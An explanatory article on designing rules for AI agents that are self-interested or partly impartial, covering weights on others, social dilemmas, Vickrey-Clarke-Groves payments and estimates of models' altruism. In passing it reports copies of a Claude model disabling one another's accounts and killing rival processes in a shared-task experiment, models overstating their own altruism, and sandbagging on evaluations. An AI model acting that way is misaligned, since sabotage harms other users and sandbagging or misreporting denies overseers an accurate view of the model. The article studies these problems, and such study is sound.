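# Designing rules for AI agents that are self-interested and only partly impartial

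## What does it mean for an AI agent to be partly impartial?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that chooses actions to pursue an objective, most often on behalf of a user. Agents that work for different people now interact over shared budgets, calendars, markets and code, and somebody has to set the rules for these interactions. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules, researchers normally assume that every participant pursues only its own objective. Many AI agents fit that assumption badly because they are partly impartial, which means that their training or instructions lead them to give other parties some weight but less than they give their own user, or to give weight to some parties and none to the rest.

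*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a case of this kind. Four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, each leave an agent in charge of their overnight jobs on a shared computing cluster. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the small chunks of text that providers use to measure a language model's work, but only 100 million are available before nine in the morning. Nadia's 40 jobs (72 million tokens) supply the evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs (54 million) for a paper, although the later runs add less than the early ones. Omar's 40 jobs (72 million) are routine checks. Rosa's build (90 million) can wait until Friday. Any agent can cancel any job, the cluster logs which agent did it, and the agents have no common goal.

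The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, or Rosa's build and a few small jobs. Nadia's agent could cancel Rosa's build at once, or it could leave everything running and hope that another agent gives way. Its choice depends partly on how much weight it gives to the other three researchers' losses.

### The basic terms

An agent's *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that agent's objective. For Nadia's agent, it might be the number of her jobs that finish. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good. If all four agents leave every job running, the budget runs out with much of the work half done, yet each agent may have nothing to gain by pausing its own jobs, because that would only free tokens for the other three.

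*Welfare* is the sum of the payoffs of all the parties counted, so anyone who uses the word has to say which parties are counted. On the cluster, these might be only the four researchers, or they might also include whoever pays for the tokens, and the best plan could differ between the two cases.

A *social dilemma* is a situation where each agent gains by defecting (choosing what serves only itself), even though all are better off if all cooperate. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition, which also includes situations where an agent gains by defecting only if the others make certain choices.

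A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what agents report or do into outcomes and payments. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a meeting scheduler that collects everyone's free times and picks the slot that suits the most people. A participant can manipulate this scheduler by claiming to be busy in order to force a time they like better. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if each agent does best by reporting truthfully. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each agent for the loss its participation causes the others, is incentive-compatible when agents care only about their own payoffs.

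### Whose interest "self-interest" is

A *self-interested* agent chooses only by its own objective. For an AI agent, that objective comes from a user, a prompt or training, and the term implies nothing about feelings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one of the company's Claude models each had to migrate the same program to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. With the model Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Since the copies were the same model, the conflict came entirely from their assigned goals.

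An agent can therefore give way without being impartial. Rosa told her agent to let the others bump her build if there wasn't room for everything that night. If the agent cancels the build, it is following Rosa's wishes, but an observer who sees only the cancellation could easily mistake it for concern for Nadia. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) prove in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that an observer can separate what an agent wants for itself from the weight it puts on others by watching it in several groups, provided that behaviour differs enough between groups.

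Developers may explicitly ask for partial impartiality. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that when Claude negotiates for one person against another, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from the people whose interests it should merely give weight to, but the document does not quantify that weight.

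### Putting a number on the weight

A simple model supplies one. Write uᵢ for agent i's own payoff. The agent then chooses so as to maximise

Vᵢ = uᵢ + α × (the sum of all the other agents' payoffs).

The *weight on others*, α, is how much the agent values one unit of another's payoff relative to one unit of its own. At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 1 it is *impartial*, meaning that everyone's payoff counts the same as its own. This is close to the principle, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought self-evident, that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Below 0 the agent is spiteful and will give up some of its own payoff to make others worse off. In the simplest case, a partly impartial agent has an α between 0 and 1.

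Recent papers often use a different formula. Huang and colleagues let each agent maximise its own payoff plus λ times total welfare, a form they take from Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. The two formulas describe the same agent. Total welfare already includes the agent's own payoff, so

uᵢ + λ × (total welfare) = (1 + λ) × uᵢ + λ × (the sum of the others' payoffs).

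Dividing everything by 1 + λ changes no choice, because it shrinks every option in the same proportion. What remains is the first formula with

α = λ / (1 + λ).

A λ of 1 corresponds to an α of one half, and a λ of 2 corresponds to an α of two thirds. Full impartiality requires an infinite λ, which is why Huang and colleagues describe the agents they prompt to maximise the group's total as having λ → ∞.

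Notation varies between papers, and the same symbol can mean different things. Apt and Schäfer write α for the multiplier that Huang and colleagues call λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis also use λ, but they divide it by the number of other agents, so their λ is a weight on the others' average payoff. In a group of five, their λ = 1 corresponds to α = 1/4, and their agents become fully impartial only at λ = 4. With two agents, their λ equals α.

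The model also assumes that payoffs share a common unit. Apt and Schäfer show that adding a constant to everyone's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the weight needed for cooperation. Doubling only Viktor's payoffs would change it. Tokens or money may provide a common unit, but a launch decision and a conference paper don't come with one.

### A prisoner's dilemma with partly impartial agents

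The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With a weight α on the other's payoff, each agent values the four outcomes like this:

| This agent | The other agent | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Value at weight α |
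|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3α |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 | 5α |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating in return is better when 3 + 3α exceeds 5, which means α is above 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating is still better when 5α exceeds 1 + α, which means α is above 1/4. The agent needs less concern for a defector than for a cooperator before cooperating is better, because cooperating with a defector lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by only 3.

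If both agents have an α below 1/4, each defects whatever the other does, and their total payoff is 2. If both have an α above 2/3, each cooperates whatever the other does, and the total is 6. By Apt and Schäfer's general result, the upper threshold is what a defector gains by leaving mutual cooperation (2) divided by what the pair loses in total (6 − 5 = 1). This gives λ = 2, which converts to α = 2/3.

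When α is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent's best choice is the opposite of the other's. In the stable outcomes, one agent cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. The total of 5 is far better than the 2 from mutual defection and only a little less than the 6 from mutual cooperation, but one user gets all of it. Neither agent will switch, because each values its current position more than the alternative. At α = 1/2, for example, the cooperator values its position at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1.5, while the defector values its position at 5 and mutual cooperation at 4.5.

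Game theorists call this kind of game chicken. Each agent would rather have the other give in, and the payoffs don't determine which one will. In another equilibrium, both agents choose at random, each cooperating with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α). At α = 0.3, each cooperates about 15 percent of the time, so both defect in roughly 72 percent of encounters and the average total is 2.9, hardly better than for two selfish agents. At α = 1/2, each cooperates two thirds of the time and the average total is 5.1. A modest amount of concern may therefore help very little unless the agents have a way to tell whose turn it is to yield.

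Partial impartiality can change the kind of problem that the rules must solve, as well as its size. With two selfish agents, a rule has to make defecting unprofitable, for example through a fine or a binding contract. If both agents are instead at α = 0.3, a coin toss that both can see would raise the total from 2.9 to 5 and split it evenly on average, without fines.

Outcomes in the middle range are even worse when the agents have unequal weights. If an agent at α = 1/2 is paired with a selfish one, the selfish agent defects whatever the other does. The partly impartial agent's best reply is to cooperate, so its user gets 0. A selfish agent would have gotten that user 1.

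The payoffs determine how wide the middle range is and what happens inside it. Apt and Schäfer's example of a prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both thresholds then fall at α = 1/2, and the agents pass straight from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 0, the order of the thresholds reverses. Between α = 1/5 and α = 1/2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, a pattern known as a stag hunt, and each agent will cooperate if it expects the other to. In that range, a credible announcement might be the only rule the agents need. Apt and Schäfer's measure does not distinguish these cases, because it is the smallest weight at which the best outcome is *an* equilibrium, and a worse equilibrium may also exist at that weight.

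### Three forms of partial impartiality

So far, α has been the same towards everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis say they assume this to keep the setting simple. Under this assumption, the agent puts *a small weight on everyone*.

Whether a small weight is enough depends on how many others an action helps. In a dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises every other agent's by 3, Apt and Schäfer's formulas imply that two agents need an α of 2/3 to cooperate. Eleven agents need only 1/15, because each act of cooperation benefits ten others. A larger group instead raises the required α when agents pay into a common pot that doubles in value before they divide it equally. Four agents then need an α of 1/3, and the requirement rises towards 1/2 as the group grows and each contributor's own share of the return shrinks. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the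 commons, where agents overuse a shared resource, no finite λ, and therefore no α below 1, makes the best outcome an equilibrium.

An agent may instead give *full weight to a favoured group only*, with α = 1 towards some parties and 0 towards the rest. Calling such an agent simply partial or impartial is not very informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts the philosopher Bernard Gert's point that one has to specify towards whom an agent is impartial and in what respect. An agent that serves its group's members equally is impartial among them, even though it gives outsiders no weight. An agent that gives everyone else the same small weight is impartial among them and partial only to its own side.

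Averaging the weights hides this difference. Suppose half of an agent's encounters are with its own group. Its average weight on others is 1/2, which is in the middle range for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. But no pair of such agents plays the middle-range game. Two members of the same group cooperate for a total payoff of 6, and two agents from different groups defect for a total of 2, so the average total is 4. Agents with a uniform weight of 1/2 would get a total of 5 if they could settle who yields. A rule for deciding who yields would not help the group-minded agents. They need a rule only when they meet outsiders, and then they need the kind that restrains selfish agents.

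Language-model agents favour their own group, but apparently not by giving a fixed weight to its label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) placed agents in about 4,400 small societies with arbitrary group names, let them play ten rounds of a point-sharing game, and then tested them in single decisions that differed in only one respect. The label alone had a large effect only when agents couldn't keep the points for themselves. When they could, the effect collapsed in every tested model that had shown it. Watching group members favour each other drove the favouritism, but an individual's own record could override it. A designer can therefore probably predict whom an agent will favour better from the group's history than from its name.

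The remaining form is impartiality that is *professed but not acted on*. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in answer to general questions with its decisions in concrete scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) measured the gap for altruism and found that, on average, models described themselves as 77.5 percent altruistic, while their behaviour was 65.6 percent altruistic. The gap varied widely between models, with grok-4-fast overstating its altruism by 33 points and llama-3.1-8b understating it by 17. These percentages are not values of α, and the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that models err in both directions.

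Rule-writers can go wrong by relying on how agents describe themselves. Suppose two agents' self-descriptions imply an α of 0.8. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents with that α both cooperate, for a total of 6, so they seem to need no rule. But if they actually choose as agents with an α of 0.2 would, both defect and the total is 2.

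## Why do designers begin by assuming self-interest?

The assumption is older than economics. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed a maxim of eighteenth-century political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave, with no aim except private interest. Hume endorsed the maxim as a rule of design but did not believe it described people accurately. He found it strange "that a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact".

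He argued that decent people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains a person who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on the party's approval for whatever serves it, and soon learns to ignore the other side's complaints. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest moves only a majority of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest members.

The maxim is therefore a precaution, and its appeal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, Farrant and Paganelli (2005) compare the two. Rules designed for knaves have no effect or lose some efficiency if people are in fact angels, while rules designed for angels lead to large losses if people are in fact knaves.

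On the cluster that Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share, a rule for knaves might be a hard quota of 25 million tokens each. No agent could take another's tokens, whatever its motives. But Nadia could finish only 13 of her 40 jobs, Omar 13 of his routine checks, and Viktor four runs. Rosa could finish nothing, because her build needs 90 million tokens. Without a quota, four considerate agents could finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's runs, while four greedy ones might spend the whole budget on half-finished work. The quota is insurance against greedy agents, and whether it is worth the lost work depends on how likely such agents are. Hume's maxim offers no way to estimate that likelihood.

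Hume's own example of a working constitution also assumes less knavery than his maxim does. He argued that the House of Commons could have seized all power, but that most members would have lost by it because the Crown had so many offices to hand out. Farrant and Paganelli read this as knaves checking other knaves. But Hume wrote that the Crown prevails "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", so he seems to have counted on a few members not being knaves.

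### From a maxim to a theory

Economists adopted the same precaution while studying how to pay for public goods, such as clean air, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. In 1954 Paul Samuelson pointed out that each person has a selfish reason to understate their interest in such a good and leave others to pay for it. He conjectured that no decentralised system could solve this problem.

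Leonid Hurwicz supplied the tools for checking the conjecture. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits him with a general definition of a mechanism in 1960. In 1972 he added the idea of incentive compatibility, which let economists analyze how selfish participants with private information would act under any rule. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed the theory further.

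*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) prize lecture, separates what a designer can change from what a designer has to accept. Legislators can change which moves are legal and what physical outcome follows from them. They have to accept the environment, which includes preferences, technology and resources. In this scheme, the weight players put on others, α, is part of the environment, so the designer has to work around it. Developers of AI agents, unlike Hurwicz's legislators, can also try to change α through training or instructions.

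Early research on distributed AI did not need to assume self-interest, because it dealt with programs that worked towards a common goal. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein recalls coining the term "benevolent agents" for these programs. In 1985 he and Michael Genesereth began to analyse programs with separate goals, and from 1989 he and Gilad Zlotkin brought mechanism design into the field. In their 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin proposed designing the rules under which programs negotiate for different owners.

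Algorithm designers also began to assume self-interest a few years later. They had normally assumed that every machine in a network runs the procedure it receives. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen (2001) instead considered networks whose participants follow their self-interest, so the designer has to make correct behaviour the most profitable option. Their main example was scheduling tasks across machines, and they found that the standard tools of mechanism design do not suffice for this problem.

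### Truthful reports and willing participants

Incentive compatibility has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, reporting truthfully is an agent's best choice whatever the other agents do, which economists call a *dominant strategy*. In the weak, or Bayesian, version, reporting truthfully is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others and assuming they also report truthfully. The weak version is easier to achieve, but it depends on the agents' beliefs, which a designer may not know.

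A truthful mechanism is of little use if nobody joins it, so designers often add a *participation constraint*, which requires that no agent end up worse off for taking part. If the rules of the shared cluster leave Rosa worse off than she would be buying tokens elsewhere, her agent will leave.

The *revelation principle* states that any outcome a mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by one in which the agents simply report their private information and do best by reporting it truthfully. A designer therefore doesn't need to search through the endless possible mechanisms with several rounds of offers, deadlines and counter-offers.

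An ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays its own bid, shows why. Suppose there are three bidders, whose values for the item are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of its value, so a bidder with a value of 60 bids 40. Now suppose the bidders instead report their values to the auctioneer's software, which bids two thirds of each report. If that bidder honestly reports 60, the software bids 40, which was already the bidder's best bid. A false report of 54 would produce a bid of 36, which the bidder could have made in the original auction but had no reason to. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the same bidder wins at the same price as before.

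The general proof has the same form. The principle is useful mainly for showing what is impossible, because if no truthful mechanism can reach an outcome, no other mechanism can reach it in equilibrium either. It doesn't guarantee that the good equilibrium is the only one. Maskin worked out when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one.

### A second-price auction with three bidders

Suppose the cluster's operator auctions one spare block of tokens. It is worth $60 to Nadia, $45 to Viktor and $20 to Omar. Their agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Nadia's agent wins and pays $45, which leaves her $15 better off.

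Nadia's agent cannot improve on this. If it bids $50, it still wins and pays $45. If it bids $40, Viktor's agent wins and Nadia loses her gain of $15. Viktor's agent could win by bidding $65, but would then pay $60 for something worth $45 to him.

The reasoning holds for any numbers. Call a bidder's value v and the highest rival bid p. Winning brings a gain of v − p and losing brings nothing, so the bidder wants to win exactly when v is above p. Bidding v achieves this for every p. The bid decides only whether the bidder wins, and the rivals' bids set the price, so the bidder gains nothing by guessing what the others will do. But the proof assumes that bidders don't care what the others pay. A spiteful Viktor would have a reason to bid $59.

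William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961, and in the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found the general principle behind it. In the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, each agent reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest reported total, and agent i pays the harm that its presence causes the others:

pᵢ = (the highest total the others could have had without i) − (the total the others get in the selected outcome).

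In the auction, the other bidders could have gotten $45 of value without Nadia but get nothing with her there, so she pays $45. Omar's presence doesn't change what the others get, so he pays nothing.

The formula also covers decisions that have no single winner. Suppose the researchers must choose between two plans for the night. Plan A runs all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's. Plan B runs Rosa's build and five of Omar's checks. With the values below, plan A is worth $80 in total and plan B is worth $75, so the mechanism selects plan A.

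| Researcher | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Others' best total without this researcher | Others' total under plan A | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 60 | 0 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| Viktor | 20 | 0 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Omar | 0 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Rosa | 0 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Omar would have preferred plan B, and his agent could get it by claiming that plan B is worth 50 to him. But he would then owe 10, the amount the others lose when the mechanism switches plans, and plan B is worth only 5 to him.

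Nadia's case shows why honest reporting is always best. Whichever plan the mechanism selects, she ends up with her own value for it, plus the others' reported total for it, minus 75. Her report cannot change the 75. Her agent therefore wants the plan with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reports, and the mechanism selects that plan if her agent is honest. The payment gives a selfish agent the same aim as an impartial one, so an agent with an α of 0 chooses as if its α were 1.

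One drawback is that Nadia and Viktor pay a total of 70, which has to leave the group. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that sharing a surplus among the participants removes their reason to be truthful, while throwing it away is inefficient. In other problems, the payments don't cover the cost of the project.

The guarantee also holds only when agents act alone. If Nadia's and Viktor's agents both report a value of 200 for plan A, neither report changes the result by itself, so both agents pay nothing.

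### What no rule can do for selfish agents

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism needs payments, but agents that schedule a meeting or vote on a plan often can't make any. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* covers rules without payments. If such a rule can lead to three or more outcomes and agents may rank them in any way, honesty is always best for every agent only if one fixed agent decides the outcome. A meeting scheduler with three possible slots must therefore either let one participant dictate the time or give some participant a reason to lie in some situations.

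Payments also have limits. By the *Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem*, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary rule can ensure that they trade whenever both would benefit, unless there is an outside subsidy. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* illustrates this with Erika, who may sell her piano to Peter. If Erika asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she risks losing only a sale that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price if the piano sells. Peter has the same reason to bid low.

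How much is lost this way depends on the case. Suppose both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible mechanism then produces a sale only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair still obtain 84 percent of the possible gains.

Designers choose which requirement to give up. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a mechanism for public goods that is efficient and balances its budget, but some participants would rather stay out. The operator of a company's computing cluster can make participation compulsory, but the operator of an open marketplace for agents probably can't.

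All these results also depend on agents making only legal moves. Hurwicz, a founder of the theory of rules for selfish players, rejected the common claim that an equilibrium enforces itself, because an agent with nothing to gain from another legal move may still gain from an illegal one. The copies of Claude that disabled one another's accounts made illegal moves, and no auction rule would have prevented them. Some enforcement can be physical, such as the devices Hurwicz mentions that slash the tires of cars leaving a parking lot by the wrong exit. For the rest, he saw a use for a few unselfish people, whom he called intervenors. They have the power to restrain others and ethical standards that rule out corruption.

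### The case for the baseline with AI agents

A loyal AI agent bids, bargains and hides information for its user much as a selfish one would for itself. Hume observed that people will go to greater lengths to serve a party than to serve only themselves, and a loyal agent always acts for someone else. Viktor cannot tell from the bids whether Nadia's agent is greedy or only devoted to Nadia, and the auction doesn't require him to know. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) applies the point to buildings where tenants, owners and energy suppliers each have their own agent. These agents have no common objective, so Ghoroghi argues that benevolence cannot govern them and that somebody has to design the rules for how they interact.

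Even if an agent cares about others, a designer has trouble finding out how much. One reason is the gap between how altruistic models say they are and how they behave. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three more. Each agent works from a context that its supervisor hasn't seen, nobody can yet determine its aims from its billions of parameters, and its explanations may not match the reasoning that produced its choice.

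Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, regard this opacity as a reason to use mechanism design. An auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how the human brain makes choices, and they hope to use incentives to guide AI agents in the same way. Their model differs from the classical one in that AI agents act as well as report information, and can hide an ability but not fake one. A version of the revelation principle still holds, so the designer need only consider mechanisms under which the agent does best by reporting honestly and then acting as recommended.

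This approach can be applied to sandbagging, where a capable model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Suppose a company decides what a model may do after seeing its results. If more capable models are also better aligned, the company can do as well as if it knew each model's abilities and aims. If more capable models are worse aligned, testing gains the company nothing, and its best option is to give every model the same permissions. How well the rules work here depends on how alignment varies with capability, which the company may not know, so it's still necessary to study models' dispositions.

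A single dishonest participant can also make a trusting rule fail. Suppose the cluster divides its 100 million tokens in proportion to what each agent says its user needs. If all the agents report honestly, Nadia gets 25 million and can run 13 jobs. If Omar's agent alone multiplies its figure by ten, it gets 77 million, enough for all 40 of his routine checks. Nadia then gets under 8 million, enough for four jobs. The other agents now have a reason to exaggerate too, even those that would prefer to be honest.

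Some evidence suggests that language-model agents respond to such rules roughly as the theory predicts. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that pair up the two sides of a market. Agents mostly reported truthfully under rules designed to make truth the best strategy, and they behaved more like the selfish calculators of economic theory than people do. But the result varied with the model and the prompt, and agents sometimes reasoned their way to poor choices when the rules were complicated. A designer who starts by assuming self-interest should therefore prefer a simple mechanism, even where a more elaborate one is better in theory.

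### Incentives that displace good motives

In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2008) objects that Hume's precaution may do more harm than it seems to. Farrant and Paganelli's comparison assumes that people stay knaves or angels whatever the rules are. Bowles suspects that the rules change people, and he cites the economist Bruno Frey's warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves.

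Bowles's best-known example comes from Haifa, where Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who picked up their children late from day care. Six centres introduced a fine for lateness, and the share of late pickups doubled. When the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, lateness stayed at its new level. Bowles thinks that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

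Suppose that coming on time costs a parent 10, that lateness costs a teacher 20, and that α is the weight the parent puts on the teacher's loss. With an α of 0.6, the parent counts that loss as 12, which is more than 10, and comes on time. Economists usually assume that a fine adds to this concern without changing it, an assumption Bowles calls separability. A fine of 4 would then raise the parent's reason to be punctual from 12 to 16. But if the fine also lowers α to 0.2, the concern shrinks to 4, and adding the fine brings the total to only 8, less than the cost of 10. If α stays at 0.2 after the fine ends, the parent keeps coming late. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in Haifa. They also imply that a fine of 7 would have worked, since the total would be 11, and Bowles grants in *Machiavelli's Mistake* that a high enough fine would have changed the parents' behaviour.

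Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability commonly fails. Incentives occasionally strengthened ethical motives but more often weakened them. In one experiment, villagers in rural Colombia chose how much to take from a shared resource that stood for their forest. For eight rounds they took an amount about midway between the selfish level and the best level for the group. Members of some groups could then talk to one another, and they took less. Other groups faced monitoring and a modest fine, and at first they took close to the best level for the group. By the last three rounds, however, the fined groups chose almost entirely selfishly and gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that talked.

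Bowles wants rules that work together with good motives, partly because real contracts rarely cover everything that matters. He doesn't conclude that designers should give up incentives.

All of this evidence concerns people. Bowles lists four ways an incentive can displace a motive, and they don't all apply equally well to AI agents. An incentive can frame a situation as one where selfishness is appropriate, which could easily affect a language model because its behaviour depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. An incentive can also convey distrust, which a model might pick up from the same wording. An incentive can change preferences lastingly, as it did in Haifa, but this is less likely in a model whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use, unless its memory carries the experience forward or its developer later trains it on such encounters. Finally, a fine can offend a person's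 desire for self-determination, and it is unclear whether a model has anything like that desire.

A designer could test this by running the same agents through a dilemma first without a fine, then with a small fine, and then with the fine removed. The designer could run this sequence both with and without giving the agents a memory of earlier rounds. If cooperation returned as soon as the fine disappeared from the prompt, a badly chosen fine would be much easier to correct than it was in Haifa.

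## How selfish or impartial are today's AI agents?

Whether to design for selfish agents depends partly on how common they are. Models' descriptions of their own altruism are unreliable, so researchers use an agent's choices to estimate α, the weight it puts on others.

### Separating concern for others from noise

A language model can make different choices in identical situations, which makes it harder to estimate how selfish or impartial it is. If an agent helps others half the time, it may care about them to some extent, or it may be choosing at random.

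An observer can tell these apart by varying how much the help is worth. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit so that another agent gains b units. By the agent's own standard, helping is then worth αb − 1. Under the *logit rule*, a common model of imperfect choice, the probability of helping is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (αb − 1))).

The precision β measures how closely the agent's choices follow its values. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and at a high β it nearly always chooses the one it values more.

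| Agent | Helps if the other gains 1 | Helps if the other gains 2 | Helps if the other gains 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (β = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Selfish (α = 0, β = 2) | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Partly impartial (α = 1/2, β = 2) | 27% | 50% | 88% |

The random agent and the partly impartial one look the same when the other agent gains 2, but only the partly impartial one helps more often as that gain rises. An analyst who assumed that agents choose perfectly would have to interpret the random agent's help as kindness. Fitting α and β together avoids this mistake.

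In a game, the value of cooperating also depends on what the other player is likely to do. Huang and colleagues therefore compute a *quantal response equilibrium*, a set of choice probabilities in which each player follows the logit rule given the other's probabilities. They compute it for many combinations of β and λ, the weight on total welfare, and keep the combination that makes the observed choices most likely.

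### Estimates for five models

Huang and colleagues had two copies of each model play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, with no contract and no instruction to be selfish or prosocial. Each game came with a story and a full list of payoffs. In one story, two rival retail chains each decide whether to "engage" or "impose" when they introduce AI. They get 5 each if both engage and nothing if both impose. If only one imposes, it gets 9 and the other loses 5. In this game, an agent needs an α above 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator, and above 0.56 to cooperate with a defector.

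The table converts their estimates to α with the formula α = λ / (1 + λ).

| Model | λ (95% interval) | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 (0 to 0.36) | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 (0 to 0.05) | 0 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (0 to 0.20) | 0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | at least 4.1 (3.28 to 10) | at least 0.80 | 0.5 |

Four of the five models are statistically indistinguishable from selfish players. The upper end of GPT-5.4's interval for α is 0.26, which is still too low for the retail chains to cooperate. GPT-5.4 Mini may be slightly spiteful, since a λ below zero would fit its choices best, but the researchers searched only from zero upwards.

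The figure for GPT-4o is only a lower bound because its β is so low. In the logit rule, β multiplies everything the agent values, so own payoff has a weight of β and total welfare a weight of β × λ. When β is small, own payoff hardly affects the predicted choices, and nearly everything depends on the product β × λ, which is about 2 for GPT-4o. Many pairs of β and λ give that product. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, scaled as Huang and colleagues scale theirs, a λ of 4.1 with a β of 0.5 predicts cooperation 63 percent of the time. A λ of 10 with a β of about 0.2 predicts 65 percent, and a fully impartial agent with the same product would cooperate 66 percent of the time. Thirty scenarios are too few to tell these apart. When the researchers raised the maximum λ in their search from 10 to 20, the top of the interval moved to 20.

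The uncertainty looks smaller in terms of α, since every λ from 4.1 to infinity corresponds to an α between 0.8 and 1. GPT-4o therefore seems to have put a high weight on others, though perhaps not full weight. It still wasn't a dependable partner, because by the same estimates it would defect in more than a third of such games.

### When nobody knows what the agent wants

Huang and colleagues knew each player's payoffs because they wrote them into the prompt. Someone observing the shared computing cluster wouldn't know the payoffs, so they couldn't tell whether Rosa's agent cancels her build out of concern for Nadia or because Rosa doesn't need it that night.

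Villin and Dimitrakakis's method resolves this by comparing the agent's behavior in different groups. Suppose Rosa's agent shares the cluster with Omar on another night, when only his routine checks are at stake. If the agent cancelled the build last time because Rosa didn't need it, it should cancel again. If it cancelled because Nadia's loss was so large, it should now let the build run.

The researchers first use recordings of each group to infer how likely each agent is to take each action in each situation. They then search for a set of goals and weights on others that would make this behaviour nearly optimal in every group at once. In theory, one extra agent is enough, because rotating it through the group lets the observer see every agent in at least two line-ups.

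They tested this on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. With the same amount of data, the error in the estimated weights was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with a single group, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. They also simulated a kitchen with three mildly spiteful cooks, two of whom worked each shift. After inferring what each cook wanted, they replaced one with an AI partner whose weight on the other cook they could set freely. It behaved almost exactly like a partner that knew the cooks' true goals. With an existing method that used only one group, raising the AI's intended altruism did not help the other cook and sometimes made things worse, because the AI misjudged what that cook wanted.

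Villin and Dimitrakakis did not test the method on language-model agents. They assume that an agent gives everyone equal weight, which is probably not true of these agents. If Rosa's agent gives way to Nadia because it has come to favour her in particular, we would wrongly conclude from the method that it cares about others in general, and Omar could not rely on it to show him the same concern.

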